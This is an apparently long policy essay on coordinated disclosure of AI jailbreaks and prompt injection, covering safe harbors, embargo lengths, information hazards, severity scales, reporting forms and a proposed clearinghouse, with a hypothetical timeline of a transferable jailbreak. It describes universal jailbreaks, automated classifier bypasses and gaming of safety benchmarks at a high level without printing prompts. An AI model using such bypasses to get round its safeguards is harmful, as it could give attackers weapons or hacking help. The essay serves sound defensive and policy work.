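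A safe harbor is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. The US Justice Department made a similar promise to ordinary security researchers in 2022, when it announced that it would stop seeking criminal charges under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it may not fully cover AI research. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug bounty platform HackerOne, told CyberScoop that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). Someone who gets a chatbot to produce dangerous instructions hasn't obviously broken into anything, so it is unclear whether a policy about hacking protects them or whether they need that protection.

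HackerOne (2026) tried to fill the gap on January 20 with a standard safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing, and to support researchers if someone else does. But adoption is optional, and Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* notes that the promise covers only systems the adopting company owns or controls. If the travel agency in the invented email case adopted it, a researcher could test the agency's booking assistant in good faith without fear of legal action from the agency. The developer whose model runs the assistant wouldn't be bound by the agency's promise, and could still close the researcher's account. Anthropic apparently hadn't adopted the standard for its public bounty by May 2026, since its program left the field for it blank.

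Many companies have written safe harbors of their own. Piao and colleagues found such a clause in 67% of the 48 policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of those that didn't. But a clause protects only the research that the policy covers. In its policy, for example, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who follow its rules for finding software vulnerabilities, and reserves the right to decide who has acted in good faith. The same policy excludes adversarial testing of its models. Anthropic says it welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email, but it doesn't say that the safe harbor extends to the testing needed to find them. The clause also doesn't mention account bans, which are probably a more realistic threat than legal action for someone who types prompts into a chat window.

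Legislators haven't provided the missing legal protection. Disclose.io, a project that promotes such protection for security researchers, reviewed ten state bills on advanced AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four of the bills had become law. None of the ten makes researchers liable for anything, but none contains a safe harbor for those who use a frontier model in authorized security work. Disclose.io worries that the bills give developers another reason to refuse requests that look like hacking. It says this is an inference, and developers were already refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills.

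For now, researchers get the clearest permission to look for biological jailbreaks by joining a private program. Anthropic gives its participants a model and authorizes them to attack it, so they needn't worry about losing their accounts over an ordinary test. In return, they give up the right to publish what they find. Researchers who want to keep that right have to test without the same permission and hope the company sees their work as research.

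## When is there a case for withholding a weakness for longer?

The private programs that OpenAI and Anthropic run for biological jailbreaks set no date after which participants may publish. Setting no date is hard to defend as a rule for every jailbreak, but a few weaknesses may justify much more than 90 days of secrecy. For some of them, it is hard to name any date when publishing the technique would be safe.

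### When waiting doesn't make publication safer

An ordinary embargo works because the developer repairs the weakness before the details are published. If no repair is coming, publishing the technique for exploiting it after 90 days is about as dangerous as publishing it on the first day, so the finder has to decide whether to publish it at all.

The case for withholding a weakness is strongest when the technique could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. Security researchers call the danger of spreading true information like this an information hazard. Suppose that publishing a jailbreak added one chance in 100,000 of an attack that killed a million people. The expected toll would be ten deaths, and few write-ups could save that many lives. Some groups would certainly want such a technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the militant group Boko Haram trains members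 in jailbreaking so they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks, and that some former members said they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons.

The weak point in this argument is the figure of one in 100,000, which nobody can measure. Someone who imagines a large enough disaster can use the same calculation to justify hiding almost anything. A finder who wants to keep a weakness secret for a long time should therefore be able to say which obstacle the technique would remove for a real attacker.

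Open-weight models add to the problem because developers can't update the copies that attackers have already downloaded. Transluce makes an exception to its usual disclosure rules partly for this reason. Prompt injection may also have no foreseeable complete fix, although deployers can at least limit what a model can do.

Test prompts may also need to be withheld for longer if they are hard to replace. If a testing organization publishes the prompts it uses to measure safeguards, a developer can train its model to refuse those prompts and pass the test without making the model any safer. When prompts are easy to write, the organization should write new ones and release the old ones. Questions about weapons are harder to replace because experts have to write them and judge the answers. The questions themselves can also reveal which steps matter in making a weapon.

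### Shevlane and Dafoe's argument

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that publication may favor attackers more often in AI than in software. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the largest versions for fear that people would use them to write fake news and reviews, and called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics also borrowed from computer security, arguing that attackers could easily build their own model and that defenders needed one to study. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and released it to show that holding it back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides were relying on computer security, a field in which openness works unusually well.

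Shevlane and Dafoe base their argument on who gains from a publication. It helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have got it anyway. It most helps those in what the two call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Publication helps defenders if they didn't already know about the problem and if the news leads more people to work on it. Even then, an effective defense has to exist and reach everyone who needs it at a bearable cost.

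Software vulnerabilities meet these conditions well. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret gives less protection. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with research on making viruses, since scientists still have no vaccine against some viruses. Nuclear research is an even clearer contrast, because the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone build better shelters against one.

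They expected AI misuse to be hard to defend against because it often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals faked the voice of a company's chief executive over the telephone, exploiting the fact that people recognize each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Software that detects AI-generated material helps less than it seems to. In experiments with Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, the articles a detector had let through were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector trained on many of them. Checking every phone call for fake voices would also require surveillance and produce false alarms. The most important defenders are often large technology companies, whose own researchers could have made the same discovery without a publication.

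Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude from this that publishing makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases in AI. Their analysis, which they call preliminary, covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of open research, such as letting outsiders see what laboratories are doing.

They were writing about AI research in general, and their premises lead to different conclusions for different weaknesses in particular models. A jailbreak in a model that runs on the developer's servers is much like a software flaw, because one company can block it for everybody. But the company needs only a private report to do that, so the possibility of a central fix is a reason to tell the developer, and to tell the public only if the developer would otherwise do nothing. A jailbreak in an open-weight model is closer to their harder cases, because a fix can't reach everyone.

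Defenders gain from reports of jailbreaks, because developers often don't find a jailbreak before outsiders do, even with large research teams. Amazon had to bring one to Anthropic's attention (or at least to the government's), and British government testers found others. The premise that defenders gain little from reports therefore fits jailbreaks badly, and the argument for withholding doesn't justify keeping a weakness from the developer as well as from the public.

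### If attackers can find it anyway

Keeping a weakness secret for longer achieves little if attackers already have an equally good attack, as they probably do for many models. FAR.AI found its universal jailbreaks by combining simple techniques that were already public. Hall argues that the one bypass in the headlines matters less than the dozens that already work without publicity, although Hall's employer is in the business of collecting jailbreaks and benefits from that view. Disclose.io's newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported in July that British government testers had found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within hours.

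Rediscovery is less likely for the best-defended systems, but that can change suddenly. The UK AI Security Institute reports that Anthropic's classifiers withstood over 3,700 hours of human attempts with only one complete success, and that the institute's own automated method then got through. At that rate, a person working full time would need nearly two years to succeed, and a team of ten about nine weeks. This estimate is unreliable because it rests on a single success, and the automated method has since made it obsolete. Anyone who keeps a jailbreak secret because it was hard to find therefore has to keep checking whether it is still hard to find.

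The reply also leaves out the attackers who would never have found the weakness themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe say that researchers should consider everyone who might misuse a discovery, not just the most capable. Suppose 20 people could find a jailbreak on their own and 2,000 could use it once someone published it. Publication would give the other 1,980 a new tool. Most of them would still lack the laboratory, materials and skill to make a biological weapon, but they would need much less equipment for a cyberattack.

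The reports about Boko Haram support both sides. They describe a group that might well be able to paste in a published jailbreak but not invent a difficult one. Yet the group is already learning to jailbreak models, without waiting for anyone to release a secret technique.

Researchers sometimes add that if they don't publish, somebody else soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because every researcher could make it, and then everyone would publish. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

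### Weaknesses nobody can fix

There is a good argument that people most need to hear about weaknesses that no update will fix, because they have to protect themselves in some other way. In June 2026, researchers at Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, an attack on the start-up code built into some iPhone chips. Apple can't change that code in phones it has already sold. TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years targets chips* (2026) describes newer hardware as the remedy. That is expensive, and someone who keeps sensitive files on an older phone can't judge whether it is worth the money unless they know about the flaw.

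Shevlane and Dafoe discuss an older example. In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with one ordinary key to a large building could work out the master key that opens every door. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and most building owners presumably didn't. But a hotel owner who had read the research could at least have changed the locks on the rooms that mattered most.

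This reply fails when the people in danger can't protect themselves even if they know about the weakness, as with a biological weapon. But a few organizations could act for them. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders more strictly, and governments can watch for suspicious purchases. To do this, they need to know what kind of help the model gives, but not the prompt that unlocks it.

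For an open-weight model, whether to withhold a weakness for longer depends on who it would harm. Businesses that run the model should be told about an unfixable prompt injection, but publishing a jailbreak that gives detailed help with a nerve agent would barely benefit them.

### Announcing a weakness and keeping the technique

Much of the disagreement disappears if the finder announces that the weakness exists but keeps the technique private. This is usually the right compromise, but it can fail if the announcement reveals too much or nobody can check it.

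Even small details can help attackers a great deal. After news of the PHP flaws leaked on October 20, 2026, the security company Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, which showed only a few further details. According to an account on Willison's weblog, copies kept circulating after Calif deleted the video, and they helped people write working exploits sooner. It is unclear how much difference the video made, because the news had already leaked. PHP's code is also public, so an attacker can use a hint to work out which part of it to read. Learning that a chatbot has a jailbreak is much less useful to attackers, because they already assume it does. But a ranking of which models give the best weapons advice would show them which model to try first.

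Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for jailbreaking AI models, announced a universal jailbreak in July 2026 but withheld the method. Keeping such a technique private is easy to justify, since a jailbreak that works on nearly everything would work on the most dangerous requests too. But outsiders then have to take the finder's word for it. A month earlier, according to SecurityWeek, Pliny had claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 shortly after its release, although Anthropic said it had tested the model extensively to ensure that nobody could easily jailbreak it. Without the method, readers can't distinguish a real universal jailbreak from an exaggerated one, or from one that the developer has already blocked. Even if no attacks follow, they can't tell whether the technique stayed secret or never worked as claimed.

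A finder can make a withheld jailbreak easier to check, most convincingly by giving it to a trusted tester, who tries it on questions the finder hasn't seen and publishes the success rate. The finder can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the jailbreak's text. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but if the finder releases the text later, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the finder had it when the hash was published. This doesn't prove that the jailbreak ever worked.

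### Who should decide

Everyone who might make the decision lacks some of the relevant facts and has some interest in the answer.

| | Knows best | Often doesn't know | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | How the technique works and how hard it was to find | Whether others have reported it, how a fix is progressing | Credit, money and attention; fear of lawsuits or bans |
| Developer | Its account records, earlier reports and progress on a fix | Whether the technique works on rivals' models | Reputation, sales and legal liability |
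| Government | Intelligence about attackers, expertise on weapons | Details of the safeguards, unless the developer shares them | Politics, or a wish to use the weakness itself |
| Neutral body | Reports about several developers | What the developers' private records show | Dependence on whoever pays for it |

The developer usually knows the most, but it also has the strongest reasons to prefer silence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to boast that their models have withstood outside testing. They also argue that developers worry about liability, noting that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm from advanced AI. OpenAI retreated from that position after a public backlash. Its testimony shows that it cared about liability, but not that any company ignored a report for that reason. Secrecy can also increase a company's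 legal risk, because a court may judge it more harshly for hiding a danger it knew about.

Anthropic's two jailbreak programs show how hard it is to infer motives. The newer one, for cybersecurity jailbreaks, lets researchers publish after agreeing on the timing and report the same jailbreak to other companies. The biological program allows neither without consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to the pressure on Anthropic after the government restricted Fable 5. They may be right, but there is also a good reason to treat the two differently. Companies can patch their software once they know what attackers can do with a model, but nobody can patch the human body against a biological weapon. This could justify keeping biological prompts secret for years, though not forbidding a researcher to tell another developer whose model has the same weakness.

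Finders also have mixed motives. Someone who claims a jailbreak but keeps it secret can get attention with little risk that anyone will prove it doesn't work. Others may sell a technique, or publish it out of anger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention an independent researcher who publicly disclosed six Microsoft vulnerabilities, and present the case as a warning to vendors that threaten researchers or break promises to them.

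A government can judge a weapons risk better than almost anyone, but it doesn't always decide on that basis. In June 2026 the US government restricted Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Anthropic described as narrow. During the restriction, Willison (2026) quoted a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who said the solution might just be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy." In July, *Policy Pulse* reported in the same issue that Washington had lifted its limits on access to GPT-5.6 Sol and that the universal jailbreaks had been found. OpenAI may have blocked them by then, and officials may have had better information than the public. Still, from the outside, it is hard to see how both decisions could follow from the same standard of danger.

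Courts sometimes order a weakness withheld for reasons that have little to do with safety. Chawake (2026), in *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline*, reports that a judge ordered an iPhone exploit taken down in a lawsuit accusing a researcher of stealing trade secrets. The exploit had been public for weeks, so anyone who wanted a copy had already had time to save one. The order probably helped the company claiming to own the work more than it helped people with vulnerable phones.

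A neutral body has the least to gain from either withholding a weakness or disclosing it, but its independence depends on its funding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want participating developers to pay for the bounties at their proposed clearinghouse, which could make the clearinghouse reluctant to embarrass those developers. It would also need to see a developer's records to judge whether a fix is coming.

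The finder and the developer can reasonably decide between themselves how to handle the first weeks, since they know the technique and have to work quickly. If either wants to keep the weakness secret past the ordinary deadline, a neutral body should have to agree, with advice from government experts when the weakness concerns weapons. Until such a body exists, the finder could at least consult a specialist who works for neither side.

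### A test for longer secrecy

The test applies only to the technique. The existence of the weakness and any protective advice should normally come out on the usual date.

1. **Severity.** Would the technique remove a real obstacle to killing many people or causing comparable damage, and are the likely victims unable to protect themselves?
2. **Likelihood of rediscovery.** How hard was it to find, and do attackers already have other techniques that work as well?
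3. **Prospect of a fix.** Is somebody working on one, when should it be ready, and will it reach the copies that attackers use?
4. **Date for review.** Who will ask these questions again, and when?

Long secrecy is justified only if the danger is serious and rediscovery is unlikely. If somebody else has a 5% chance of finding the technique each year, the secret has about an 86% chance of lasting three years. At 50% a year, that chance falls to 12.5%, so a plan to keep the technique secret for three years would probably fail. How long the secrecy should last depends on the prospect of a fix, and the review keeps a temporary decision from becoming permanent because everyone forgot about it.

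The email flaw in the invented case fails the first question because the travel agency can disconnect its mailboxes, so the flaw should be disclosed by the ordinary deadline. A hard-to-find jailbreak that gives useful help with a biological weapon passes all the questions. If it affects only models on developers' servers, the finder could keep the technique private until every affected company has blocked it, with a review every 90 days. Once they have all blocked it, publishing a general description should be safe, though the exact prompt may still help someone write another jailbreak.

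If the same jailbreak affects an open-weight model, no fix will reach every copy, so a yearly review makes more sense. The reviewers should end the secrecy if the technique becomes public elsewhere, or if newer open-weight models give the same help without a jailbreak. Publishing it would then add little danger, and researchers could learn from it.

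## Which practices of coordinated disclosure can AI adopt?

Withheld jailbreaks need periodic review, but nobody has that job for AI models yet. Computer security took about thirty years to develop its coordinators, deadlines, catalogs and severity scores. In 2026 several organizations built or proposed versions of these for AI, and some of the practices carry over much better than others.

### Deadlines

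The first version of Transluce's disclosure policy, dated August 27, 2026, sets a limit of 60 days for security vulnerabilities, compared with the 90 days Google Project Zero allows. The policy counts only a small minority of jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, mainly universal ones and those that unlock help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Sixty days is probably enough for these, since Anthropic blocked the technique in Amazon's report within 18 days and a developer that needs longer can ask for an extension.

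A deadline puts less pressure on AI developers than on software vendors. Few responsible researchers would publish a prompt that gets a model to help with a biological weapon just because a company was late, and Transluce's policy allows it to withhold such material. A developer that misses the deadline therefore faces an announcement that its model has a serious unfixed weakness, without the details. The announcement works only if customers or officials care about it.

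Transluce's policy sets no standard deadline for behavioral flaws, which include manipulation and the sexual grooming of minors. Transluce considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during a waiting period, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public in the meantime. If a chatbot behaves sexually toward children, the case for publishing early is strong because parents can act on the news immediately.

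The two categories don't quite cover every weakness. A weakness counts as a security vulnerability only if it has a feasible technical fix, but a universal jailbreak in an open-weight model has no fix that reaches every copy. Transluce would presumably handle such a jailbreak under its exception for dangerous information.

Another exception lets Transluce skip the advance warning if a developer has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or has a pattern of retaliating against researchers. This gives developers a reason to treat researchers decently. But if the weakness allows prompt injection, the likely victims are the developer's customers, who have no say in its policy. Warning the developer, even a hostile one, would usually protect them better than skipping the warning.

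Transluce may also redact personal information. When a developer gives it special access under a non-disclosure agreement, it may have to depart from its policy, but it promises to follow the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows. Testers with this kind of access may therefore be less free than others to publish what they find.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organizations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish a disclosure policy and follow it. SecureBio, a member that tests models for biological risks, says it applies the standard by showing each report to the developer before publication. The developer can mark confidential business information for removal but has no right to remove unfavorable results. If SecureBio leaves something out, it states whether the omission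 materially affects its conclusions, and it also discloses if its access to the model was inadequate.

Rules like these would make it harder for a developer to advertise six months of outside testing while hiding the 12 jailbreaks the testers found. However, AEF-1 binds only the evaluators that adopt it, and a developer that dislikes its conditions can hire an evaluator that hasn't adopted it.

MLCommons limits how much detail it publishes and sets no repair deadline. All eight models in its 2026 jailbreak benchmark have open weights, so waiting for a fix would achieve little. Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible and considered the worst harm that could realistically follow. They gave each model an overall grade, but reported results for each type of harm only as averages across all eight models. They expect to keep reporting only averages for weapons that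 kill indiscriminately, but to eventually publish each model's results for child sexual exploitation, because child-safety experts told them this would help organizations that respond to such abuse.

They first want to be able to give margins of error. The benchmark used only 24 basic prompts for each type of harm. If a model answered 6 of the 24 unsafely, its true rate of unsafe answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 45%, even before counting the automated judge's mistakes. A developer could have blocked publication only if its model's license or terms prohibited benchmarking, and none did. If developers start adding such clauses, this rule will become a loophole.

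### One report for everyone

A developer has to reproduce a reported problem, and the model's name is rarely enough for that. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people can use it through Anthropic's website or other companies' products. Longpre and colleagues reviewed 12 reporting systems and found that most forms ask only for the model's name, or leave the rest to an open text box.

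The systems' forms also varied in length, from 7 fields to 53. Three systems let the reporter stay anonymous, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organizations in some way, although there was little sign that developers shared reports with competitors. Only CERT/CC and Google asked on their forms whether the reporter had already gone public or was about to. Recipients need to know this to judge how urgent a report is.

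*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presents a paper in which 34 authors called for better reporting, coordination and protection for researchers. FLARE-AI, released as a demo on July 1, 2026, is an attempt to build the reporting part. Its form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form doesn't accept the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal.

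The other two answers determine which questions come next. Researchers who tried early versions wanted a short form, while the organizations that receive reports wanted detail. As a compromise, the form has six required fields and up to 30 in total. It produces a file in a standard format that the recipients' software can read. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the answers, and doesn't keep a copy of the file unless the reporter chooses to send it somewhere.

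CERT/CC is one possible recipient of reports about weaknesses in AI models. According to Carnegie Mellon University, reports go into VINCE, the center's vulnerability coordination platform, where its experts and a specialist team for AI security incidents review them. If a report warrants it, they arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also assign a CVE number or publish a note about the flaw.

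Most of FLARE-AI's routing doesn't work yet. When Zhu and colleagues released the demo, only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports directly. For the others, a researcher gets a finished report and a list of places to send it. This should still take less time than filling in a dozen forms, but nobody has measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

CVE numbers work better for weaknesses in a coding agent or a database, where a company can look up whether it runs a vulnerable version, than for weaknesses in an online model. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that users of an online model usually can't see its version, and can't reproduce a problem once the developer has fixed it.

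A different kind of public record, like the one Anthropic keeps for the software bugs it finds, might suit online models. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, a finding that is still secret appears only as a date and a cryptographic hash. If developers kept such a list for jailbreaks in their own models, with the date of each fix, outsiders could see how many were unfixed and for how long without learning the prompts.

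### Rating how bad a jailbreak is

To decide which reports to handle first, software vendors often use CVSS, a system that rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of a similar system called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which rates jailbreaks on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Widely available tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or a big time saving for experts |
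| Breadth | How many different attacks does it help with? | A single vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can attackers get the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public |

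The sum of the scores gives a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of its total score. Reviewers can raise the provisional level, for instance if a fix is unlikely soon, but can't lower it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example of each extreme. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behavior for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a textbook example of attacking a database is CJS-0.

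Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, attackers would have gained a great deal, so the jailbreak would have had a high rating. If a jailbroken model does the same thing today, the capability gain is zero, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it called the jailbreak in Amazon's report minor.

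Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools makes sense, but the comparison should leave out other models that have the same unfixed weakness. Otherwise, if one jailbreak works on five companies' models, each company could argue that the other four already offer attackers the same capability, and all five could give it a low rating.

A bigger problem with the discoverability axis is that a jailbreak that took months to find and one that a trusted reporter is keeping quiet can both score zero, although their risks are very different. If a researcher finds a jailbreak in an afternoon and tells only the developer, the next person may find it just as quickly.

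The low score could also discourage private reporting, because researchers could earn less for it if a bounty program paid according to the level. A developer could make its record look better by keeping jailbreaks confidential for as long as possible. One remedy would be to score how hard the technique was to find, and to record separately who is known to have it. A private report would then leave the difficulty score unchanged, and the urgency could still rise after a leak.

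Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that many organizations used CVSS scores to decide what to fix first, although the scores don't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or what they could reach through it. A severity score for jailbreaks could have a similar limitation, because a jailbreak that matters little in a customer-service chatbot could be very dangerous in an agent that controls a company's production systems. Deployers would have to adjust the score for their own systems, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't.

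The newsletter's author also objects to developers maintaining the scale that rates their own models, and prefers a scoring system from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. The author helped found that project and so isn't a neutral judge, but the objection is fair. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading developers, proposed its own system modeled on CVSS in November 2026. This could stop each developer from inventing a separate scale, but developers would still be rating their own models.

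### Reports without a non-disclosure agreement

Anthropic launched its program for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 together with the draft scale. The program's terms are much closer to those of ordinary software disclosure than to the biological program's. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing, and warn other companies.

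The program covers one model and one kind of danger, and it pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to Anthropic's own warning that someone with a valuable jailbreak may prefer to sell it to criminals if no legitimate channel pays well.

The pair also mention no deadline for Anthropic to agree to publication. In its bounty program for software vulnerabilities, Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal even that a vulnerability exists without its written permission. Yet under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, Anthropic aims to publish the flaws it finds in other people's software after 30 or 45 days. It could accept a similar deadline for reports about its own models, at least for disclosing that a weakness exists.

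An open channel also needs people who answer reports. On December 5, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a complaint from a researcher who, with collaborators from CERT, had described several ways around Anthropic's safeguards in July. The researcher says one of these methods still works and Anthropic doesn't reply to emails. This is one person's allegation, but a rule requiring a reply within, say, five working days would make such complaints easy to check.

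### Failures that need statistics

None of this helps much with a model that is merely wrong too often. For such cases, Cattell and colleagues proposed a separate procedure called coordinated flaw disclosure. They define a flaw as unexpected behavior outside what the model's designers intended. A single mistake usually doesn't qualify, because some mistakes are expected. The maker of a spam filter learns very little from one message that gets past it, but a simple method for getting any message past it is worth reporting. A few kinds of failure, however, are serious enough that a single instance is unacceptable.

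In intermediate cases, the reporter has to show a pattern of errors. Suppose a developer states that its model gets at most 1% of questions about medicine doses wrong, and a pharmacist finds 5 wrong answers among 200. That is more than twice the stated rate, but a model with an error rate of exactly 1% would get 5 or more wrong about 5% of the time by chance. If the pharmacist picked the 200 answers because they looked suspicious, the evidence is even weaker. Chance would not plausibly explain 20 wrong answers in a fair sample of 200.

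Under the proposal, the developer would extend the model card (the document describing a model) to state exactly what the model is for and what its limits are. An automated system would rerun the reported cases. An independent panel would settle disputes, because otherwise a developer can dismiss a valid complaint with statistics that no outsider can check.

A developer might also try to escape responsibility by defining the model's purpose too narrowly. It could write that a chatbot isn't for medical advice even though millions of people ask it about their medicines. Cattell and colleagues would therefore let the scope expand to include common uses the developer didn't plan for.

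Longpre and colleagues describe a trial at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024. Participants received model cards, wrote reports that had to be statistically valid, and could take disputes to an independent panel. The trial showed that the procedure can work at an organized event, but it is less clear whether a company would accept a panel's ruling against a product that earns it billions.

### A clearinghouse

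Barton-Cooper and Gleave think developers could make several improvements without a new organization. Non-disclosure agreements could allow disclosure to governments and other affected developers. Each developer could publish its grading criteria in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them, and let researchers appeal to such an expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and the decision would appear in published statistics.

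A longer-term proposal is a clearinghouse that would take reports about every developer's models all year. Its staff would check who was reporting, test the jailbreak and grade it by a common standard. They would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government agencies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Developers could share examples of the attack through the clearinghouse and use them to train their classifiers. After the embargo, the finder would get public credit, help with publishing and a reward. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took.

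Those statistics might be the most useful part of coordinated disclosure for AI developers to adopt. Google Project Zero can show how often vendors meet its deadlines because it publishes its record. Nobody can do the same for jailbreaks, because each developer keeps its own records private.

Checking identities would deter some people from reporting. FLARE-AI lets people report anonymously, which matters to an employee who fears dismissal or a researcher who fears a ban. A clearinghouse could also accept anonymous reports, and check the identities only of people who want a reward or access to other people's findings.

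### Four objections

Bad reports could bury the good ones, particularly now that AI can write a convincing report in seconds. Jailbreaks are easier to check than most software vulnerabilities, because the clearinghouse can run the reported prompt. Suppose it receives 3,000 reports a year, of which 60 are real. If an automated judge passes all of the real ones and wrongly passes 8% of the rest, specialists have about 300 to read. The judge would need regular checking, since Maple and colleagues found that AI judges tend to label safe answers as unsafe. Reports of bias or unreliability would take longer to check, because each needs a proper sample.

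If each of those 300 reports takes a specialist one day at $1,500, checking them would cost $450,000 a year. Paying $50,000 for each of, say, 20 universal jailbreaks would cost another $1 million. Leading developers could easily afford this between them, but a volunteer project could not. Small developers may still struggle, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that machine-readable reports may favor companies with the staff to connect their systems.

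A more serious objection is that a clearinghouse's collection of working jailbreaks could leak, since it would be an attractive target for criminals and foreign intelligence services. FLARE-AI reduces this danger by storing nothing centrally, but a clearinghouse has to keep each technique at least until developers have fixed the weakness. It could then replace most of its copies with hashes.

Sending reports widely adds risk. FLARE-AI can suggest sending a report to incident databases as well as developers, and these databases exist largely to inform the public. Someone reporting a working jailbreak should send the databases a description without the prompt. It would be safer still if the form automatically removed the prompt for any recipient that doesn't need to reproduce the attack.

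Finally, developers may refuse to take part. Some already exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs, and a Chinese company might not want a clearinghouse to share its weaknesses with American agencies. A coordinator can still warn a developer that hasn't joined, and can say publicly if it gets no answer. Public grades add a little pressure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a summer 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-.

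Large customers probably have more influence over developers than an index does. A bank could require its AI supplier to respond to reports from the clearinghouse within a week, much as many companies already ask software suppliers about their security procedures. A developer with no such customers could keep ignoring reports.

### A transferable jailbreak, day by day

The following hypothetical case assumes that a clearinghouse exists. CERT/CC could already do the notifying and publishing, but the common rating and the shared attack examples are still proposals. Developers C, D and E run their models on their own servers, and F publishes an open-weight model.

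| Day | What happens | Still vulnerable | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | In one afternoon, a researcher finds a prompt that makes C's and D's models write working attack programs, and sends one report to the clearinghouse | C, D, E, F | Nothing |
| 1 | The clearinghouse tries the prompt on a dozen models and finds that it also works on E's and F's | C, D, E, F | A hash and a date |
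| 3 | A specialist rates the jailbreak CJS-3, with zero for discoverability. The clearinghouse notifies all four developers, a government agency and the cloud platforms that host F's model, and a 60-day embargo begins | C, D, E, F | Nothing new |
| 10 | E has not replied. The clearinghouse announces who has received a report | C, D, E, F | The four developers' names and the publication date, day 63 |
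| 12 | C's new classifier blocks the jailbreak. C shares 1,000 variants of the prompt with the other developers | D, E, F | C has a fix |
| 15 | D trains its own classifier on C's variants | E, F | D has a fix |
| 24 | A stranger posts a similar prompt on social media. The clearinghouse raises the rating to CJS-4 | E, F | A warning that E's and F's models are vulnerable |
| 27 | Two large customers ask E about the warning, and E replies to the clearinghouse | E, F | Nothing new |
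| 34 | E blocks the jailbreak | F | E has a fix |
| 63 | The clearinghouse publishes an advisory. The researcher publishes the method, since a similar one is already public | F | The full history and the technique |

D benefits most, because it is safe nine days before the post appears. If the researcher had told only C, D would have first heard of the jailbreak on day 24, from the same post that attackers were reading. If D then needed nine days to block it, as C did, its model would have been vulnerable until day 33.

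The jailbreak itself hadn't changed when its rating rose on day 24. The researcher had found it in only an afternoon, so somebody else was always likely to find it soon. If the scale had scored ease of discovery, the jailbreak might have been rated CJS-4 from day 3, and E might have taken the first message more seriously.

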